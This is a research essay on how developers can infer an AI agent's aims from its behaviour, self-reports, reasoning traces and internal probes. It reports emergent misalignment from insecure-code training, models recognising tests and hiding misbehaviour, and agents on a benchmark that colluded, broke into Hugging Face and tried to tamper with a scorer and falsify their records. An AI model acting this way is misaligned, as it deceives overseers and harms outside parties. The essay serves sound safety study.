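Two copies of a model trained on the same outputs may still behave differently later. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Betley and others in which researchers trained language models to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for, without warning them. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

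In a control experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this data did not show the broader bad behaviour. The 2025 study's explanation was that the assistant's action in the control makes sense without assuming that it has malicious intentions.

Anscombe's idea of action under a description fits this contrast well. The code is the same in both datasets, but in one the assistant is providing a teaching example, and in the other it is putting a weakness into an unsuspecting user's program. The request makes the difference, as the man's reasons did in Anscombe's example of the man at the pump.

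Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, found that the request also affects how a model learns from the code. He calculated the probability a Qwen model assigned to each part of the code and how training on each example would change the model. The results tended to be similar for examples from the same dataset but were often unrelated or opposed for examples from different datasets, although the code was identical. So the model was not learning only to copy the code.

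The researchers supplied the insecure code, so neither copy had chosen to write it for a reason. The requests also differed, so the copies learned different responses to different situations. The result therefore does not establish that only one copy had learned to intend harm, and someone who identifies intentions with dispositions can accept it without supposing a hidden difference behind identical behaviour.

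Giordani also proposes an explanation that doesn't involve a new aim. He thinks training on insecure code weakens the effects of earlier safety training, so the bad behaviour returns. In one of his comparisons, the misaligned model gave a harmful answer about the same probability as the original model had before instruction training, while the instruction-trained model gave it a much lower probability. Even if he is right, a developer who looked only at the code would not have known which training had weakened those effects.

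The control model also gave misaligned answers under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version of the data and asked it the usual questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave almost no misaligned answers. When they added a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code still gave almost none. The effect did not clearly appear in GPT-4o, where only 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

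The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one training set, 20% of the recipes were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. A tester who never mentioned the sea would have found no misaligned answers.

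### Telling a model why it is misbehaving

Developers can try to influence what a model learns from an output by choosing its context. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training data telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then left the instruction out when they used the model. In one example, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals.

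They applied the same method to insecure code and to data showing reward hacking. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment once they removed the instruction, though the models still wrote insecure code or hacked rewards as trained. For insecure code, it also worked to tell the model that its code often contains a subtle error. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention errors did not work.

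Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad output less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. They think the teaching requests in the 2025 control worked in a similar way. But in another of their experiments, answers that were not obviously malicious also caused emergent misalignment. These answers expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers propose that the model "perceives" malign intent even in these answers. This is possible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because nothing in the answers shows such intent.

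Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by the company, the technique substantially reduced the misalignment that came from learning to reward hack. However, their own experiments show that a cue can still trigger misaligned behaviour after inoculation prompting. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers even when that instruction was replaced with a harmless one, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same harmless instructions did not have this effect on the original model.

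The inoculated models learned to write insecure code without becoming generally hostile under ordinary questioning. The training made their behaviour depend more on context, which a test cannot detect if it leaves out the relevant context. The result is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the training gave the models a better aim.

### When a model recognises the test

A phrase about fishing can change a model's behaviour without the model detecting a test. But Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models can also detect tests and behave differently in them.

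This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of a shared aim, because a patient agent that recognised every test would have the same record as the correctness agent.

Bad behaviour in a test is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour, but what it shows also depends on what the model believes. A model that thinks it is solving an artificial puzzle may break rules that it would respect in someone's real project. A model may also mistake a real setting for a simulation, so behaviour it would limit to simulations can occur outside them. Khursheed and colleagues mention a case reported by Anthropic in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

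METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation, and noted that the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these tendencies, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous ones. It would be more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

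METR's warning applies to results like GPT-6 Astra's on SWE-bench Pro, where the model had no violations in 96 passes. Astra may have come closer to doing what its developers want, or it may have learned not to cheat where someone is likely to notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and says that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on whether the model recognises evaluations. Another 96 passes on the same benchmark would not show which explanation is right. The developers would need tasks that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence from inside the model.

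## Looking inside the agent and asking it

When people can't tell someone's aim from her behaviour, they usually ask her. The developer can ask her coding agent why it fixed the leap-year rule, and it may answer that it wanted the program to be correct. But the test agent could give the same answer, just as it could write the same program, so the answer's value as evidence of the agent's aim depends on how the agent arrived at it. The developer could also read what the agent wrote while working, or examine its internal states.

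### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's question "Why?" is useful because people can usually answer it without investigating themselves. She held that people know what they are doing intentionally "without observation". The man at the pump knows he is filling the cistern without watching his arm and inferring it, but he would have to hear the pump's rhythm to learn that he was beating it out.

Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but the shopper's guides what he does, while the detective's only records it. If the shopper's list includes butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. Anscombe called the shopper's knowledge of what he is doing "practical knowledge".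 People can still lie about their reasons, but practical knowledge explains why we can learn something from an honest answer that we could not learn by watching.

An agent's statement "I wanted the program to be correct" could be like the shopper's list and express the plan that guided the agent's work. It could instead be like the detective's list if the agent read its finished code and worked out what the code was probably for, which the developer could have done herself. It could also be a stock answer that the agent learned in training and would give whatever it had been doing.

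### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Anthropic ran experiments in 2025 to test whether language models can report on their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for such a report. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier text. Finally, the model must have registered that it was in the state, rather than just being more inclined to produce a certain word. The experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

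The method is called concept injection. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded a model's activations when they asked it to tell them about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that represented bread. They then told the model that they might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Because they had chosen the concept, they knew the right answer.

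Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly identified the injected concept in about 20% of trials when the researchers used the best strength and injected it in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one trial, the researchers injected a pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have hinted at the concept.

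The model still failed in most trials, and it did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When the researchers asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even in successful trials, the model may have invented the other details it gave, such as its claim that the thought stood out unnaturally.

In another experiment, on intention, the researchers asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer themselves with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually said the word was an accident. If they had injected the pattern for bread into its activations before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly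 on a record of what it had been about to say, and not only on the text of the conversation.

This gives a developer some reason to take seriously a model's account of what it meant, but it also shows how the account can be wrong. The model claimed it had chosen to say "bread" when it had not, and it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. It seems to have compared its output with a record of an earlier internal state. That is closer to the detective's method than the shopper's, even though the record was inside the model. A plan to say one word is also much simpler than an aim that guides a whole programming job.

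Other studies the paper reviews come closer to what the developer wants to know. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly selected weights for their features. It could then report those weights accurately without seeing its own choices. The developer would like her agent to report how much weight it gives to correct programs and how much to passing tests.

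However, these models had no apparent reason to hide what they had learned. A patient agent would have a reason, and knowing its own aim better would not make it more willing to reveal that aim. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests that introspection might help models deceive people. It also found that models can represent something without writing about it. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, it represented aquariums more strongly than when they asked it not to think about them. By the last layer, the representation had faded to its normal level, so it had almost no effect on the text.

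### What reasoning traces leave out

A developer can read an agent's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do, instead of asking about its reasons afterwards. A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the request affects the answer through the trace when reasoning is faithful, but can affect it directly when reasoning is unfaithful. In that case, the trace may be a plausible rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway.

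A common test is to slip a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, researchers check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same kind of test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. These are the results for the five kinds of hint that added text to the question:

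| Hint about the answer | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave it in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The hint about the grading system is the most relevant to the date program, because a model that gives the wrong answer because the grader will mark it correct behaves like the test agent. In more than a fifth of these cases, the model's trace did not show that this was its reason.

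The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to their size. They also depended on how Young measured them. His main judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, counted 69.7% of traces as faithful. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, counted 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledging them and possible updates to the model. These figures are therefore more useful for comparing hints and models within one study than for estimating how far to trust traces in general.

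Traces were still much more revealing than the answers users see. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. So a developer who reads only her agent's final report may miss reasons that appear in its trace.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace may be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. The trace could then give the argument that decided the answer and leave out only the opinion that prompted the model to reconsider. Conversely, a trace can mention a hint that had no influence.

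Tests that use multiple-choice questions may also understate how informative traces are for long jobs. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies have found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. On easier questions, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent could probably pass one faulty test without writing down its aim, but planning a takeover of the company's servers without writing down any of the plan would be harder.

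Training could weaken this advantage. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time. If a trace includes a plan to deceive the developer, she has good reason to worry, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent shares her aim.

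### Reading motives after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, though the break-in would naturally suggest an attempt to steal the test answers.

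Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning traces. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours, they found a way to produce the expected answers without completing the tasks, so they had little to gain from an answer key. But they believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained an answer, and would fail them for cheating. In fact, OpenAI had not implemented this check. Someone who saw only their actions, and knew how the scorer worked, would have wondered why they didn't just submit the answers they had. The traces and messages revealed the false belief that explains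 what they did instead.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the most common reason agents gave in their traces for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared infrastructure and credentials. METR adds that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

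Some of the agents' choices support this account. Several ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but would give the others information about the scorer. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have had no reason to do this. One agent noted that its run would end before it could benefit from an experiment, but went ahead for the sake of the others. Another cancelled a riskier experiment to avoid failing its own task. The agents seem to have cared about both their own results and the group's, and to have weighed them differently.

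The traces are also better evidence than answers the agents might have given an investigator. Although many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. They appear to have thought the scorer would not look at it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning traces, which gives them less reason to think anyone is scoring the traces.

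METR acknowledges that its findings are uncertain. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them and select passages. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, although all the examples METR found were small and obvious tests.

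These problems affect some conclusions more than others. The finding about the scorer is supported by the agents' messages, their traces and the fact that they already had the answers they were supposedly stealing. Greenblatt also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but this finding is less secure because it depends more on the judgement of analysis agents that tended to be charitable.

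### Decoding what an agent represents

A developer who could identify an agent's aim from its internal states would not have to rely on what it wrote. Interpretability researchers study what these states represent and what they cause. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with a simple goal. They showed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B an entire grid as text and had it move one step at a time to a marked square.

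They first studied the model's behaviour. It reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door on its way. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Agents in the earlier game also went on collecting keys they didn't need, but it is hard to tell from the moves alone whether this model had the key as a goal or was confused about the task.

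The researchers then trained probes, programs like the one that read the Othello board from a model's internal activity. A probe predicted whether each square of the grid contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing, and was right about 70% of the time. The resulting map was imprecise, but even on the largest grids (15 by 15 squares), the probe's top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two squares off.

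The researchers used this map to check whether a wrong move made sense given what the model seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but mistaken about where it was. A developer could use similar evidence to decide whether an agent that gives the wrong answer about whether 1900 was a leap year is trying to make the test pass or is mistaken about the rule.

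Overall, the decoded map accounted for fewer of the model's moves than the real grid did. On average, 82.5% of moves were right according to the map, compared with about 87% according to the real grid. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible locations of the model and the goal, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more locations also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

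They also looked for plans in the model's activations just after it had reasoned. A probe predicted the model's next move from these activations 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The best probe predicted the first five moves in a row 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing.

These results do not show that the model's behaviour depends on what the probes found, because a probe can pick up information that the model does not use. When the researchers altered the model's activations to change where it or the goal appeared to be, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

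More fundamentally, the map is evidence of what the model believed about the grid, but the evidence that it wanted to reach the goal still comes from its moves. The probe found the square that the instructions marked as the goal, and it might have found the same square in a model that was trying to avoid it. The probe also found the walls, which the model was not trying to reach.

### Does interpretability need behaviour?

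Friedman and Duede think this limit is general. They argue that researchers cannot identify an internal state as a belief, desire or intention without observing how the system behaves across many contexts. They object to Goldstein and Levinstein's remark that behavioural evidence about language models is limited but "we have perfect internal access" to them. Researchers can have access to every number in a model without knowing which of those numbers amount to an intention.

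They argue that a probe tests only for the concept its designers chose. In the Othello experiments, researchers got very different results depending on whether they labelled each piece by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe for truth might be detecting what most people believe, if the two coincide in all of its training examples. Friedman and Duede describe a truth probe that was trained on affirmative sentences and then failed on sentences with negations.

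The difficulty is even clearer for the two coding agents. Suppose the developer trains a probe to detect the intention to write a correct program, using jobs with sound tests. In every example, a correct program also passes the tests. Even if the probe makes no errors, she can't tell whether it detects the aim of writing a correct program or the aim of passing the tests. To separate them, she needs examples in which the tests are wrong, the same divergence cases she would use to test the agent's behaviour.

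Even a state that represents the right thing may play the wrong role. Friedman and Duede use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as true when deciding what to do. A builder might accept that the timber will arrive late, and plan for that, while believing it will probably come on time. A probe could fail to distinguish the two states. We could tell them apart by checking whether the builder still treated the timber as late when a delay would matter less. It may be just as hard to use a probe to distinguish an intention to pass the tests from a mere expectation that they will pass.

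Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can hide a wrong aim or make a lack of ability look like a wrong aim. Friedman and Duede accept that models may behave differently when they detect an observer, and they want behaviour to guide interpretability research, not replace it.

Their example of electric fish shows how observing behaviour and studying mechanisms can work together. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching fish hunt that those signals were mainly communication, and that prey produce much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism in the fish. Watching the fish hunt helped them decide what to test, but they could not have found the mechanism that way.

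The best reply to the objection builds on this point. Even if researchers need behaviour to learn what an internal state is, they may not need it every time they look for that state. We calibrate a thermometer with melting ice and boiling water, and then use it to measure temperatures in between. Similarly, a developer could train a probe on jobs with faulty tests, where the two agents behave differently, and then use it on a job with sound tests, where they would write the same program. If the probe still distinguished the two agents, it would give her information that her agent's behaviour in that job could not. Internal evidence would also reveal a system like Block's machine, which only looks up its replies.

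This works only if the state the probe detects is also present when the tests are sound. An agent might start aiming to satisfy a test only after it notices that the test conflicts with the specification. In that case, the probe would find nothing in an ordinary job, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the agent would never cheat. A probe that succeeds in one setting may fail in another, as the truth probe did on negations.

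Calibration is hardest for the patient agent, because developers have no confirmed examples to learn from and it may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a hidden aim and then checking whether auditors can find it. Marks and colleagues audited a model of this kind in 2025, and Young cites their study as showing that hidden objectives can persist even under careful monitoring. A successful audit would show that a method can find a deliberately trained aim, but it would be weaker evidence that the method could find one that arose by accident, since the model might represent that aim differently.
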